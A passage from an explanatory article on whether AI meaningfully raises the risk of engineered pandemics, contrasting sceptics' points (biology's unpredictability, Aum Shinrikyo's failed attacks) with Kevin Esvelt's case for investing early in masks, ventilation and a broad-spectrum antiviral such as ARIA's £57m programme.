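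The broader reason for doubt is that biology is hard to predict with a computer. A virus that escapes a vaccine also has to multiply and spread, and a change that helps with one can make another worse. Models have limited data on these trade-offs, so their designs need laboratory tests, which take time and often fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, organisation and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known deaths. RAND's Steph Guerra told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

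The sceptics are therefore more convincing about what attackers can do now, and Esvelt largely agrees with them about today's models. He is more persuasive about timing, because a country can't replace its buildings' ventilation after an outbreak begins. Masks and cleaner air would also help against natural diseases, so governments don't need to settle the dispute before paying for some of these measures. The case for spending much more purely to prepare for an engineered pandemic depends more heavily on how likely one is.

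Physical protection also can't replace the other defences. People need surveillance to know when to start wearing masks, and vaccines or treatments so that they can eventually stop. A medicine that works against many viruses would weaken Esvelt's argument about vaccines. Highfield (2026) reports in *How Science Works* that Britain's research agency ARIA is spending £57m on a search for one that protects against any respiratory virus. Part of the money is for studying people who were exposed to Covid-19 but didn't become infected. They are difficult to study because, when the immune system stops an infection very early, every available test may show no sign of it.
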